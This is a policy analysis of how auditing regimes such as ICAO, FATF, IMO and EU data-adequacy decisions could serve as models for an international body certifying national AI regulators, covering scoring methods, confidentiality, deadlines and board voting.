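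The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements". Countries reached them in 51 per cent of assessments of their institutions and organisation, but in only 34 per cent for technical safety and evaluation and 27 per cent for accountability. Sixteen of the 24 countries had such arrangements for setting standards, six for reporting incidents and five for controlling how AI is deployed. High-income countries did better overall.

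The tiers are too generous for a certifier. A bill that is still before parliament counts as dedicated legislation, so a country with such a bill and one investigation into an AI product could reach Tier A. A country can earn Tier B for testing if a domestic institution, including a company, has published the results of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, even if no official has looked at them. The study relies on public evidence, so a failure to find an arrangement does not mean that none exists. It gives no overall scores or rankings and cautions against treating the results as a judgment on any country.

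Schwab and colleagues took a narrower approach. They read laws, guidance, strategies and bills in June and July 2026 and recorded who bears the duty in each relevant provision and how binding it is. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

Counting rules is a poor way to grade a regulator. Of the 382 provisions across the twenty jurisdictions, Britain has 44, more than almost any other, and 12 of them are binding. But all 12 are in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Ten of the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. The provisions on testing look similarly weak. Of the 136 on evaluation, 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 for an independent evaluator, with some allowing either. Most name a type of test without defining what counts as failing it.

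According to the abstract of the study, no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the study's detailed findings include one in Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. If the detailed findings are right, South Korea, like the EU, already has part of what a certifier would look for.

Schwab and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They built their criteria partly from EU law, so the EU's good result is unsurprising. They recorded authorities' powers but not their staff, budgets or technical skill, and except in a few interviews they could not see whether anyone obeyed the rules. The study also leaves out the United States and China, the two regimes whose certification would matter most. A certifier could use this method to check laws, but would need access to the regulators to judge anything more.

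### Do governments agree about the risks?

Trager and colleagues make their scheme conditional on enough international agreement about minimum standards. National laws so far show little of it. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions across twenty jurisdictions. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one concerned manipulation, children's safety or human rights and justice. Across all twenty, only one concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

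This does not prove that governments are indifferent to those dangers. The study left out defence and national security law, where some of the relevant rules may be. Governments also tend to legislate where they can extend a suitable existing law, as with criminal codes, which covered the abuse of children long before AI could generate images of it. Still, negotiators would have few national rules on the gravest risks to build on.

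Even when governments name the same risk, they respond to it differently. Schwab and colleagues describe four approaches to the risk of people losing control of an AI system. Ethical guidelines in the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales, an Australian state, calls for a working off switch and limits on self-replication. India wants human approval for critical autonomous actions. The EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed under certain conditions. An auditor could check for an off switch fairly easily, but would need much more evidence to tell whether a system might deceive someone.

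The World Internet Conference report treats crime and misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most urgent priorities. It says the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe are not understood well enough, but it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release. It also favours making existing national rules work together while letting different systems of governance coexist. This approach is closer to a standard of equal effect than to a single licensing law, and may be the most that China and the United States could both accept.

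Schwab and colleagues report two views on whether agreement will deepen. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that states will not coordinate meaningfully until there is a cross-border AI crisis, because private companies hold the information about what models can do and rival states will not bind themselves. Others expect voluntary commitments to gradually become shared tests and market expectations. If so, a certifier could start with a modest standard and tighten it as practice converges.

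Governments probably agree enough now to set a standard for procedure. Most could accept that a regulator should be able to obtain information from developers, have models tested, receive incident reports and stop a dangerous release. They have not agreed on which test results should stop a release. Two certified regulators could therefore run the same test on the same model and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. Developers would have a reason to prefer the more lenient country, and countries would still compete to regulate less, which certification was designed to prevent.

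## How auditors examine a regulator

Auditors can read a country's AI law remotely, but they have to go through the regulator's files, meet its staff and look at its past decisions to find out whether it could, in practice, get records from a developer or stop a dangerous release. ICAO has audited aviation authorities this way since 1999, and its procedures show how much work these audits take.

### ICAO's audit, from notice to score

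ICAO decides each year which states to visit, taking into account each state's earlier results, amount of aviation and progress in fixing known problems. According to ICAO's *CMA activity phases* (2011), a state received 120 days' notice and had 30 days to accept. It could ask for a postponement for compelling reasons, but ICAO reported any refusal to its Council, a governing body of 36 states.

The state then assesses itself by describing its aviation sector in a questionnaire and answering a standard list of questions, which the auditors will also use. The list had 790 questions between 2022 and 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Each one covers a narrow point, such as whether the regulator makes sure that airlines train their pilots to use collision-avoidance equipment, an example from ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop*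 (2024). The auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory, and leave out questions that do not apply to the country.

ICAO audited the United States in July 2024, for the first time since 2007. Twelve auditors from ten countries were to spend two weeks reviewing the Federal Aviation Administration, the accident investigators and the Defense Department, among others, according to The Express Tribune's *UN Aviation Council initiates audit of US air safety supervision* (2024). American officials later described their preparations in a slide presentation, ICAO's *USOAP Audit of the United States*. They had started in January 2023. Few of the staff who dealt with the 2007 audit were still there, so they trained their colleagues and held mock audits. They also tried to find and fix likely weaknesses before the auditors came. A regulator that has prepared for 18 months may look better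 than it normally is, though some of the improvements will presumably last.

The auditors had nine working days. If all 790 questions applied, each auditor had to settle about seven a day, in a country with more than 5,000 air operators. They could therefore check only a small sample of the regulator's work. They questioned officials and asked for documents. The officials complained that the auditors wanted large amounts of evidence at short notice, did not coordinate with each other, and had no authority to settle disagreements during the visit. A government at risk of losing its AI exports would probably object much more strongly.

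In an ICAO audit, the state has to show that it complies. If ICAO cannot get enough evidence of this, it issues a finding, which changes the mark on one question to "not satisfactory". A regulator that does good work but keeps poor records can therefore do badly in the audit. The same rule makes sense for AI, because an auditor who had to prove that a regulator was failing would depend on that regulator for the evidence.

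After the audit, the state writes a plan to correct each problem, and ICAO checks the evidence before it changes the mark. This takes a lot of staff time. Jackson (2021), in *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process*, counted 36,407 open plans in June 2021. ICAO had never assessed 6,250 of them, and states had changed another 15,110 since ICAO first assessed them. States considered 11,097 of their plans complete. ICAO's regional offices told Jackson that states were sometimes frustrated that their score stayed the same after they had fixed a problem.

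The public sees much less of an audit's findings than the audited state does. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that each state received a full confidential report, which officials of other states could read, and chose whether to publish all of it or just a one-page chart. States now agree to let ICAO publish their results, and its *Safety Audit Results* lets anyone compare countries' scores. The detailed reports can still be confidential. When Canada scored 64 out of 100, the public learned the details because a news agency obtained the report, according to AVweb's *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit*.

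### FATF's mutual evaluations

FATF relies more on its assessors' judgment. Its members evaluate one another. The current, fifth round of evaluations produced its first reports in 2025 and includes the evaluations of Canada and Türkiye that FATF adopted in June 2026.

The country first sends an account of its laws, along with evidence that they work, such as figures on prosecutions, confiscated money and bank inspections. Experts in law, finance and policing from other governments study this material with the help of FATF's secretariat. They then spend a few weeks in the country interviewing officials, police, prosecutors and banks. The banks can tell them how often the supervisor visits and what it asks. Afterwards the country comments on the draft report, reviewers from outside the team check it, and FATF's members discuss it before publication.

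Each of the 40 Recommendations gets one of four ratings, from compliant to non-compliant. Each of the 11 outcomes is also rated on a four-level scale, from high to low effectiveness. FATF publishes the full report, including the reasons for the ratings, but does not combine the ratings into an overall score. The country then receives a list of its most important problems and normally has three years to deal with them. FATF plans to complete the current round in about six years. The previous round took roughly a decade.

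An AI certifier could interview developers as bank assessors interview banks, but the interviews would be less reliable. A bank can criticise its supervisor without much risk when the assessors speak to many banks. If a country has only two frontier developers, the regulator will know who complained. Developers may also praise a weak regulator because they prefer one. The certifier would have to check what they say against the files.

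### Shipping and medicines

IMO's auditors also come from member states. They examine how a state oversees the ships that fly its flag, the foreign ships in its ports and safety along its coasts. Trager and colleagues describe IMO as a clearing house that collects information about compliance, which governments then use in their own enforcement. IMO also aims to help states improve, so an audit leads to advice as well as criticism. A certifier would find it harder to combine the two, because a state that expects advice will show auditors its weaknesses but has good reason to hide them if it could lose trade as a result.

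The World Health Organization grades national medicines regulators on four levels of maturity. At level 1, a country has some parts of a regulatory system. At level 3, the system is stable and works well, and at level 4, it performs at an advanced level and keeps improving. The regulator first assesses itself, then WHO's assessors check the result and help it plan improvements. A scale like this can require a regulator to meet every condition for a level, so that good paperwork can't make up for a missing power, as it could if the grade were an average.

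### What a score of 75 per cent can hide

ICAO calculates its score, which it calls effective implementation, as follows:

Score (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with satisfactory marks on 600 of 750 applicable questions scores 80 per cent. Every question counts the same, whether it concerns a training record or the power to ground an airline.

The world average was 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, but states averaged 78.3 per cent on basic aviation law and only 57.1 per cent on resolving safety problems. The difference was widest in western and central Africa, where states averaged 82.6 per cent on law and 35.7 per cent on resolving problems. A state can pass a law fairly quickly, often by adapting another country's, but it needs money and trained inspectors to enforce it for years.

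Suppose that an AI certifier has 200 questions and that two invented states each satisfy 150 of them.

| Questions satisfied | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, staff and procedures (120 questions) | 84 (70%) | 114 (95%) |
| Licensing, inspection and enforcement (80 questions) | 66 (82.5%) | 36 (45%) |
| All 200 questions | 150 (75%) | 150 (75%) |

State A has a patchy law and outdated manuals, but its regulator knows where the country's large data centres are and once halted a training run within a day. State B has an excellent law that allows its regulator to stop any dangerous training run. In practice the regulator cannot do so, because it doesn't know which data centre is hosting which run, and its orders take effect only after a court hearing several months later, when the developer would already have finished the model.

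State B loses credit for one question, or half a percentage point, because of this failure. If it did no more than write the six laws or procedures it still lacks, its score would rise to 78 per cent and overtake State A's, but it would still be unable to stop the run.

ICAO has partly dealt with this problem. It now also calculates separate scores for implementation, which covers licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems, and for priority questions, which have a significant effect on safety. On implementation, State A would score 82.5 per cent and State B only 45. But both scores are still averages, so a regulator could do well on them without being able to stop a training run. A certifier should make a few abilities compulsory, including this one, and refuse a certificate to any state that lacks any of them.

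A score can also mislead because auditors leave out questions that don't apply. A hypothetical State C has no frontier developer, so the auditors leave out 40 questions about supervising one. It satisfies 130 of the remaining 160 and scores 81 per cent, more than State A or State B, although nobody has seen it regulate a frontier model. ICAO brings such questions back when a state's situation changes. For AI, this could happen within months if a foreign company built a large data centre in State C. The score would then fall just as other countries were starting to rely on it.

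Scores from different years are also hard to compare. New Zealand received 70.05 per cent in its 2025 audit, lower than in its previous audit. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) attributes the drop to a more systematic method and says ICAO stressed that the lower score did not mean conditions were unsafe. Canada's score fell from 95 in 2005 to 64, and its regulator also defended the country's safety. Stricter auditing probably explains part of these falls, but a regulator that had become worse would give the same explanation. ICAO also recalculates scores whenever it revises its questions, which is probably why the American score changed from 91.13 to 90.9 per cent in 2020 without a new audit. An AI certifier would have to revise its questions more often, so it should publish how much of each score change comes from the new questions.

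### What an AI audit would sample

An auditor of an AI regulator could not review every decision and would have to choose a few to examine closely. The regulator should not choose them, because it would naturally pick its best work.

An auditor could start with the licence files, choosing one approval, one refusal and one licence whose conditions the regulator had changed, and following each from application to decision. The file should show who checked that the training took place on the hardware named in the application, and how. If the regulator has never refused an application or changed a condition, the auditor should ask for examples of applications that worried the staff, though the developers it regulates may simply be careful.

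For each evaluation report, the auditor needs to know who ran the tests and what result would have stopped the release. The regulator should have set that standard before it saw the results, since it is tempting to find reasons to accept a model that a large company is ready to sell. The auditor could also look for questions that the regulator's staff sent to the developer, because a regulator that never questions company reports is probably not reviewing them.

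ICAO requires states to set minimum qualifications for technical staff and keep training records. It also recommends paying inspectors enough to recruit and keep them. The world average score for qualified staff is 63.21 per cent, one of the three lowest among the eight critical elements. AI regulators have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. An auditor could count how many specialists had left in the past two years and how many of them had gone to developers they used to supervise. Auditors could also interview the junior staff who do the testing, because senior officials can often describe a system well without being as good at running it.

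Enforcement records show what happens after the regulator finds a problem. An auditor could pick one problem and note when the staff discovered it, when they ordered a correction, when the developer made the correction, and who checked it. ICAO expects states to track safety problems until they are resolved, and states do worst on this requirement.

An incident tests all of these at once. One example is the US directive of June 2026 on foreign nationals' access, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. The government acted on a report of weak safeguards, so it knew about the problem before it intervened. An auditor would need to know how long it had known, whether Anthropic had found the problem first, and which office had tested the claim.

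An auditor would learn the most by asking whether the officials knew that Anthropic could not check nationality. If they did not, they lacked a basic fact about a product they regulated, and their directive had a much wider effect than they planned. If they did, they had in effect ordered a worldwide shutdown, and the file should show who approved it and why. The auditor would also want to see the evidence that persuaded them the models could safely return after 18 days. The auditor could check most of this without knowing how users got past the safeguards.

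### Can auditors judge what they cannot see?

Trager and colleagues say that international inspectors at a frontier developer could learn its algorithms, data preparation methods and training settings, even by accident. They might also store information that someone could copy or steal. Under certification, only the national regulator would see these secrets, acting as a "firewall" between the developer and the international body. Trager and colleagues think secrets could still leak through the standards, because the people who write them need to understand the latest models.

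The audit can also leak secrets. The files that best show whether a regulator is competent, such as training plans and safety evaluations, also contain the most secrets. A strict firewall would keep auditors from seeing these files.

Auditors could learn a lot about a regulator without seeing technical secrets. They could read the law, interview staff, check dates and penalties, and confirm that the regulator had received an evaluation and asked questions about it. Some technical information is also fairly safe to share. Trager and colleagues point out that a regulator can know how much computing power a model used and how well it performed without knowing its algorithms. Testing whether a model gives instructions for terrorism may not require much secret knowledge either.

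The auditors could not tell whether the regulator had judged correctly. Suppose a developer tells its regulator that a new safeguard blocks dangerous requests, and the regulator approves the model two weeks later. The auditors receive the developer's explanation with the technical parts blacked out. They can see that the regulator read it and approved the model, but not whether it was sound. A regulator that believed everything it was told could have the same file as a careful one.

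Auditors could read the full documents at the regulator's office without taking copies, though an expert could still remember a good idea from them. The state could insist on auditors it trusts, but its rivals would then have less reason to trust the result. The American officials advise other governments to decide in advance what kinds of evidence they will share and how, and they involved lawyers in approving their own evidence.

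A certifier would learn more about a regulator by testing its staff than by reading redacted files. The certifier could build its own model with a hidden dangerous capability and ask the staff to evaluate it. Because the certifier would know the right answer, it could judge their competence directly, and no developer would have to reveal anything. However, the staff would know they were being tested, and the model would probably be much simpler than the latest commercial ones. The certifier would also need skilled staff of its own.

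ICAO has a separate programme for airport security, where publishing a weakness could help an attacker. ICAO's *The Audit Process* says the audited state gets a confidential report within 60 days, and its *Confidentiality* says ICAO keeps the reports under strict physical controls. ICAO shares the results with other member states through confidential channels but does not publish them. An AI certifier could likewise keep evidence about the security of models private while publishing its conclusions about laws and staff. Sharing that evidence with every member would be harder to accept, because governments all want to keep bombs off aircraft but some might want to steal a rival's model.

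Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from the way the IAEA handles intelligence about secret nuclear programmes. The agency limits access to a few staff, punishes breaches of confidentiality and has strengthened its security against hackers and intruders. Governments can brief the director general privately, and powerful states make sure they trust whoever is selected for the job. The agency also kept its own ability to check whether the intelligence was true. Trager and colleagues cite Allison Carnegie, one of their co-authors, and Austin Carson, who argue that these protections led governments to share more.

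The IAEA is an imperfect comparison because governments that give it intelligence usually want it to act against someone else, and the information would be of little use to them if they kept it secret. A government under an AI audit would be handing over its own companies' secrets and would gain only a better chance of a certificate. If it could get the certificate without sharing them, it would have no reason to take the risk. Protections like the IAEA's could make sharing safer, but the certifier would also have to penalize refusal, for example by marking a question unsatisfactory when the state withholds the evidence for it.

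The firewall therefore protects secrets better than it helps auditors judge the regulator. Countries with frontier developers may find that trade-off acceptable, since they would probably refuse to join without the firewall. For other members, a certificate would show that a regulator has the right powers and staff and follows its own procedures, but they would still have to trust its judgment about particular models.

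### Audits every few years, models every few months

ICAO does not have the staff to audit all its members regularly. Jackson found that 11 per cent of states had received no visit or other check from the programme for more than ten years, and another 23 per cent for between five and ten years. These gaps cast doubt on the accuracy of their scores. ICAO carried out between 9 and 13 full audits a year from 2016 to 2019, and at that rate it would need about 17 years to cover its 193 members. The pandemic stopped all visits from March 2020. At the end of 2024, ICAO had still never audited six states, including Somalia and Yemen.

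Money was a large part of the problem. Jackson counted 20 posts funded by ICAO's regular budget, while other work depended on temporary funds and experts lent by governments. Three of the eight audit areas had no dedicated officer. Seventy people were waiting to finish their auditor training, which required taking part in audits.

Regulators change, so audit scores go out of date. ICAO compared consecutive audits of the same states between 2014 and 2024. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. Some of these changes may reflect stricter auditors, but a ten-year-old score is still a poor guide to a regulator today.

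AI would make an audit go out of date much faster. In 2023, Trager and colleagues cited an estimate that the size of leading models had been doubling every ten months. If that pace continued through a six-year FATF round, models would become about 150 times larger between evaluations. The new models might also do things the regulator had never had to test for. An authority with ten good specialists might be well prepared at the first audit and badly understaffed long before the second.

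The questions would also go out of date. ICAO used its 2020 list until it published a new one in 2024, and gave states more than eight months to learn the new questions before it began using them. That is reasonable in aviation, where states need time to change their rules. An AI certifier could keep a stable list of questions about laws and powers and replace the technical questions every year, though states would then have less time to prepare.

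A certifier could also collect information between visits. ICAO introduced what it calls continuous monitoring in 2013, and states now report changes through an online system. ICAO can send a state a mandatory request for information and issue a finding if the answer is late or incomplete. An AI certifier could send such a request after every serious incident and receive an answer in weeks, though the state would write that answer itself. ICAO generally checks a new law or procedure from its headquarters, but often has to visit to see whether the regulator is using it.

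The certifier would have an advantage over ICAO because few countries currently have frontier developers. It could visit those countries' regulators every year and others much less often. ICAO sent twelve auditors to the United States for two weeks. Equivalent visits to five regulators would take 120 weeks of auditors' time, or less than three years' work for one person. Preparation and reporting would take much longer, but a small organisation could manage the work. The regulators could not spend 18 months preparing for each visit, so the certifier would have to ask for less and give shorter notice, which would also leave them less time to rehearse.

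The United States and China would then face far more audits than any other country, and they are also the most able to refuse. The certifier could defend the difference by noting that ICAO also plans its audits according to risk. It could also give every certificate an expiry date, so a state that postponed its audit would lose its certificate without anyone having to accuse it of anything. This would be fair only if the auditors came on time. New Zealand waited 19 years between full audits, and under an expiry rule it could have lost its certificate because the auditors were late.

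## How an audit becomes a finding, and who decides

After an audit, someone has to decide whether the problems the auditors found justify a formal finding, how long the government has to fix them, and when they count as fixed. The auditors often don't make these decisions themselves. The people who do may represent governments that trade or compete with the audited country.

### From a poor evaluation to the grey list

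FATF starts from the ratings. In its fourth round of evaluations, the last before the current one, a country came under review for possible listing if it met any of four tests:

- It got one of the two lowest grades on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations.
- It got one of those grades on at least three of six key Recommendations, which include making money laundering and terrorist financing crimes.
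- Its effectiveness was low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two.
- Its effectiveness was low on at least six outcomes.

FATF could also review a country that refused an evaluation or that a member nominated because of a specific threat. The four tests are numerical, but a nomination depends on the nominating government's judgment.

A country that meets a test for listing first has a one-year observation period after its evaluation report comes out, according to the trade publication AML Intelligence. If it has not fixed the problems by then, FATF's plenary can add it to the grey list. The plenary is a meeting of member governments that updates the lists three times a year, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026).

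Kuwait went through this process between 2024 and 2026. FATF had monitored it once before, until February 2015. Members discussed a new evaluation in June 2024 and had concerns about whether Kuwait's system produced results, according to Financial Institutions News (2024). Kuwait then adopted a national strategy, improved its legal framework for financial sanctions and did more to supervise banks. FATF acknowledged "significant progress on the vast majority" of its recommendations.

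The members still put Kuwait on the grey list in February 2026, 20 months after they adopted the evaluation. Under its action plan, Kuwait must give estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones more guidance on reporting suspicious transactions, make its register of company owners accurate, and investigate more cases involving cash carried across the border.

Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then FATF's president, welcomed promises by Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to carry out their plans, according to Мінфін's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Such promises are not entirely voluntary. FATF puts countries without a plan on its list of high-risk jurisdictions, as the consultancy Comsure explains in *Jersey* (2026).

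In June 2026 Kuwait used its right to postpone its first progress report, so FATF repeated its February statement. In October the plenary removed four countries from the list, but not Kuwait.

One of the four was Côte d'Ivoire, which FATF had listed on 25 October 2024. In June 2026 the plenary decided that the country had substantially completed its plan, which justified a visit. Inspectors then had to check that the reforms were in use and that the government was still committed to them. FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

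FATF is more flexible about deadlines than its language suggests. In February 2026 it said that all the deadlines for Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco had expired with work still to do. It removed all three from its list in October. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that they had finished "within agreed timeframes", which seems to contradict the earlier statement unless FATF had extended the deadlines. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021, and its deadlines have also expired.

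Patience makes sense when a country is poor or in crisis, as Haiti is, but FATF can also lose patience. It has told Vietnam to make tangible improvements by February 2027 or face unspecified next steps.

The black list has two levels. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but for Myanmar it asks only for stricter checks on customers and transactions, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF leaves governments to decide whether to apply stricter checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, and Jersey now treats Kuwait as a higher-risk country.

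FATF's members can vote to grey-list a country without directly imposing a penalty on it. IAIO members would probably hesitate longer before making a finding if their own laws cut off trade as soon as a state lost its certificate.

### An immediate danger, and a list of those who pass

Aviation has a faster procedure for dangerous cases. ICAO's auditors may raise hundreds of ordinary findings, but a Significant Safety Concern is much more serious. ICAO uses it when a state lets the holder of an authorisation keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. Even a country with a respectable average score can receive a Significant Safety Concern if its regulator lets an unsafe airline fly.

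ICAO auditors visited Thailand in January 2015. The country reportedly satisfied only 21 of the 100 criteria they inspected, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. ICAO issued a significant safety concern (SSC) that June, after Thailand's aviation department failed to deal with the shortcomings adequately, and lifted it in October 2017.

An AI certifier could define an equivalent, such as a regulator leaving a developer's licence in force when it knows the developer cannot protect a dangerous model from theft. The certifier could then act before it finished scoring the rest of the system.

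In shipping, by contrast, IMO lists the states that pass. Under the international convention on the training of seafarers, states send IMO an account of how they train and certify crews. A panel of experts examines it, and a committee of member governments decides whether to confirm that the state fully implements the convention. IMO published the first "white list" in December 2000, which named 71 countries and Hong Kong. Other states can in principle accept certificates from listed countries, though their port inspectors can still check individual crews.

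The IAIO's certificates would amount to a white list, which is easier diplomatically because members would not have to vote to condemn anyone. But a state could be missing from the list because it failed, never applied, or is still waiting for its audit, and trading partners would treat all three cases alike unless the IAIO published its reasons.

### Governments, officials, experts and judges

| Decision | Who examines the state | Who decides |
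|---|---|---|
| FATF grey listing | Experts from other governments, with FATF's staff | Member governments, by consensus |
| ICAO Significant Safety Concern | ICAO's auditors | ICAO's officials |
| IMO white list | A panel of experts | A committee of member governments |
| EU data-protection adequacy | The European Commission | The Commission, after a vote by member states; judges can annul it |

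Governments that reach a finding together are more likely to act on it, because each has accepted it. But they also have allies and trade interests to protect, and if decisions require consensus, a few members can block a listing. The certifying body's own officials can act faster and more consistently, as ICAO's did with Thailand, but a powerful state may reject a finding from people it regards as mere administrators. Experts are probably the best judges of the facts, but they are less suited to deciding how much disruption to trade a given failure justifies.

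In the first three systems, a state that disagrees with a finding can argue and send more evidence, but it can't take the finding to a court with the power to overturn it. The European Union's system gives judges that power.

### Two certificates struck down in court

The European Commission in effect certifies foreign legal systems when it decides whether a country protects personal data adequately. If it decides that a country does, EU law lets companies send personal data there freely.

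In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection authority that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The authority refused to investigate, relying on a European Commission decision from 2000 that approved Safe Harbour, a scheme American companies joined by declaring that they followed certain privacy principles. An Irish court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down the decision in October 2015. The judges held that a foreign country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and found that the Commission had not established that American law limited the agencies' access or let people challenge it in court.

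The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, with an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. The court struck this down too, in July 2020, because American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson was not independent and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. More than 5,000 companies had signed up. The judges gave them no grace period, but companies could still send data under approved contract terms if those gave enough protection. The Commission adopted a third decision in July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who had challenged it, appealed.

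The court annulled the EU's own decision because the Commission did not have good enough grounds for what it had certified. It could not order the United States to change its surveillance laws. Judges could likewise review the grounds for an AI certificate without being experts on AI.

Schrems was also challenging a certificate that both governments wanted to keep. If only states that failed an audit could appeal, nobody could contest a certificate the IAIO had granted too generously, and that may be the more dangerous mistake. The IAIO could let other members, or people harmed by a certified country's AI, ask for a review.

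It is less clear which court would hear the case. The EU has judges whose rulings bind the Commission, but a body without a treaty would have no such judges. A company could sue its own government for blocking trade because of an IAIO finding, but courts in different countries might disagree about the same finding. The judges would also need evidence. American surveillance law is mostly published, but the files that show whether an AI regulator did its job may contain secrets that even the auditors never saw.

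### Do powerful states escape?

Critics suspect that FATF would never list a country as powerful as the United States. Before FATF's latest evaluation of the United States, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether the country would "ever be grey listed".

FATF published the evaluation on 1 December 2026. It rated American effectiveness high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and judged that the country fully or largely met 30 of the 40 Recommendations, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). It placed the United States in enhanced follow-up, which is separate from the grey list, and gave it three years to carry out a list of priority reforms. Both regular and enhanced follow-up now begin with a report three years after the evaluation, so at first the difference is probably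 mostly reputational.

The critics' best evidence concerns shell companies, which criminals can use to hide who owns their money. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) gave the United States a low rating on the outcome that covers this problem. In 2021 Congress passed a law that made companies report their real owners. In response, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the US rating on the relevant Recommendation from non-compliant, the lowest grade, to largely compliant.

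In March 2025 a new administration exempted American companies from reporting their owners. It has since made the exemption permanent and will delete the information it had collected about American owners, according to Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026). FATF criticised the change in its December report, but the United States is not on its grey list. Kuwait is on the list partly because its ownership register may be inaccurate.

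The comparison is less damning once the other ratings are included. The United States did poorly on two outcomes, short of the nine that the fourth-round test required. It also did better on outcomes than Canada, which FATF rated substantial on six and moderate on five. But Canada met 36 Recommendations while the United States met 30, and FATF put Canada in the milder regular follow-up, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). FATF was therefore formally stricter with the United States than with Canada.

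Large countries have also been on the list. Türkiye and South Africa both belong to FATF and the G20; Türkiye left the list in June 2024 and South Africa in October 2025. Russia was on an earlier FATF blacklist from 2000 to 2002, before it joined FATF.

Russia's recent treatment is better evidence for the critics. FATF suspended its membership in 2023 but has not listed it. Ukraine's finance ministry argued in 2024 that Russia's partnership treaty with North Korea was grounds for blacklisting, and the February 2026 plenary again took no new decision about Russia, Мінфін reports. The European Union has put Russia on its own blacklist. FATF's members may have thought that Russia did not meet their criteria for listing, or some may have protected it. Because the plenary meets in private and decides by consensus, outsiders can't easily tell which.

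FATF says it applies the same standards to everyone. FinIntegrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide for companies, describes the evaluations as designed to be "rigorous, technical, and apolitical". According to FATF (2022), it has also changed its listing rules to target the countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system and support those with little capacity. Under changes made in October 2024, it prioritizes its own members and richer countries for review, and normally does not prioritize the least developed countries. FATF's current president, Giles Thomson, called the American system solid, effective and in many respects a world leader, and urged the government to close the gaps on company ownership.

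In October 2026 FATF's plenary agreed to give countries with little capacity tailored assessments and more support. Thomson said that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had low ratings, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* (2026). If FATF listed countries on ratings alone, it would mostly list poor ones.

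These changes address the complaint that FATF is too hard on weak states, but the complaint that it is too easy on strong ones remains partly unanswered. According to FATF's own evaluation, the United States faces one of the largest and most complex illicit-finance risks in the world, so a gap there should matter more than the same gap in Kuwait. But the tests count poor ratings and don't measure how much harm each weakness does abroad.

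FATF's rules favour large, capable states, which can make up for one serious gap with good results elsewhere. FATF does not appear to have bent these rules for the United States. An AI certifier that counted ratings in the same way could certify a country with excellent laws and staff that had decided, for political reasons, not to regulate its largest developer. Compulsory conditions would prevent this only if the people who decide were willing to enforce them.

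### Who would sit on the IAIO's board

Trager and colleagues consider this one of the hardest parts of their proposal. The great powers all want to stop nuclear weapons spreading and aircraft crashing, but their interests in AI partly conflict. Some states might use the IAIO to learn about their rivals' companies. States without advanced AI might fear that a few rich countries would write rules for everyone.

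Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. These seats would be reassigned as countries moved ahead or fell behind, and other states would also have a say. They also mention permanent seats, votes weighted by the size of each economy, and consensus, which in practice tends to favour powerful states. They accept some unfairness because powerful states might otherwise stay out.

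The voting rule matters as much as who holds the seats. Suppose the IAIO had a board of 20, with six seats reserved for the leading AI states, and needed a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, to refuse or withdraw a certificate. Seven members could block either decision, so the six would need only one ally to protect each other.

If an independent panel made the finding, and it took effect unless 14 board members voted against it, the six would need eight allies to block it. Members of the World Trade Organization similarly adopt rulings on trade disputes unless one side appeals or everyone, including the winner, agrees to reject them. Barring a state from voting on its own case would also help. The leading states would like this version much less and might refuse to join.

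If the IAIO were a non-profit body or a public-private partnership, governments could share control of it. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria both have governments, companies and charities on their governing bodies. The Forest Stewardship Council gives environmental, social and economic members equal voting power so that industry cannot dominate.

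Private bodies can usually act faster but have less legitimacy. ICANN, the non-profit body that manages internet domain names, works well, yet governments often complain that they have too little control over it. They would complain much more about a private body whose decisions could reduce their trade. AI companies on its board would also help judge their own regulators.

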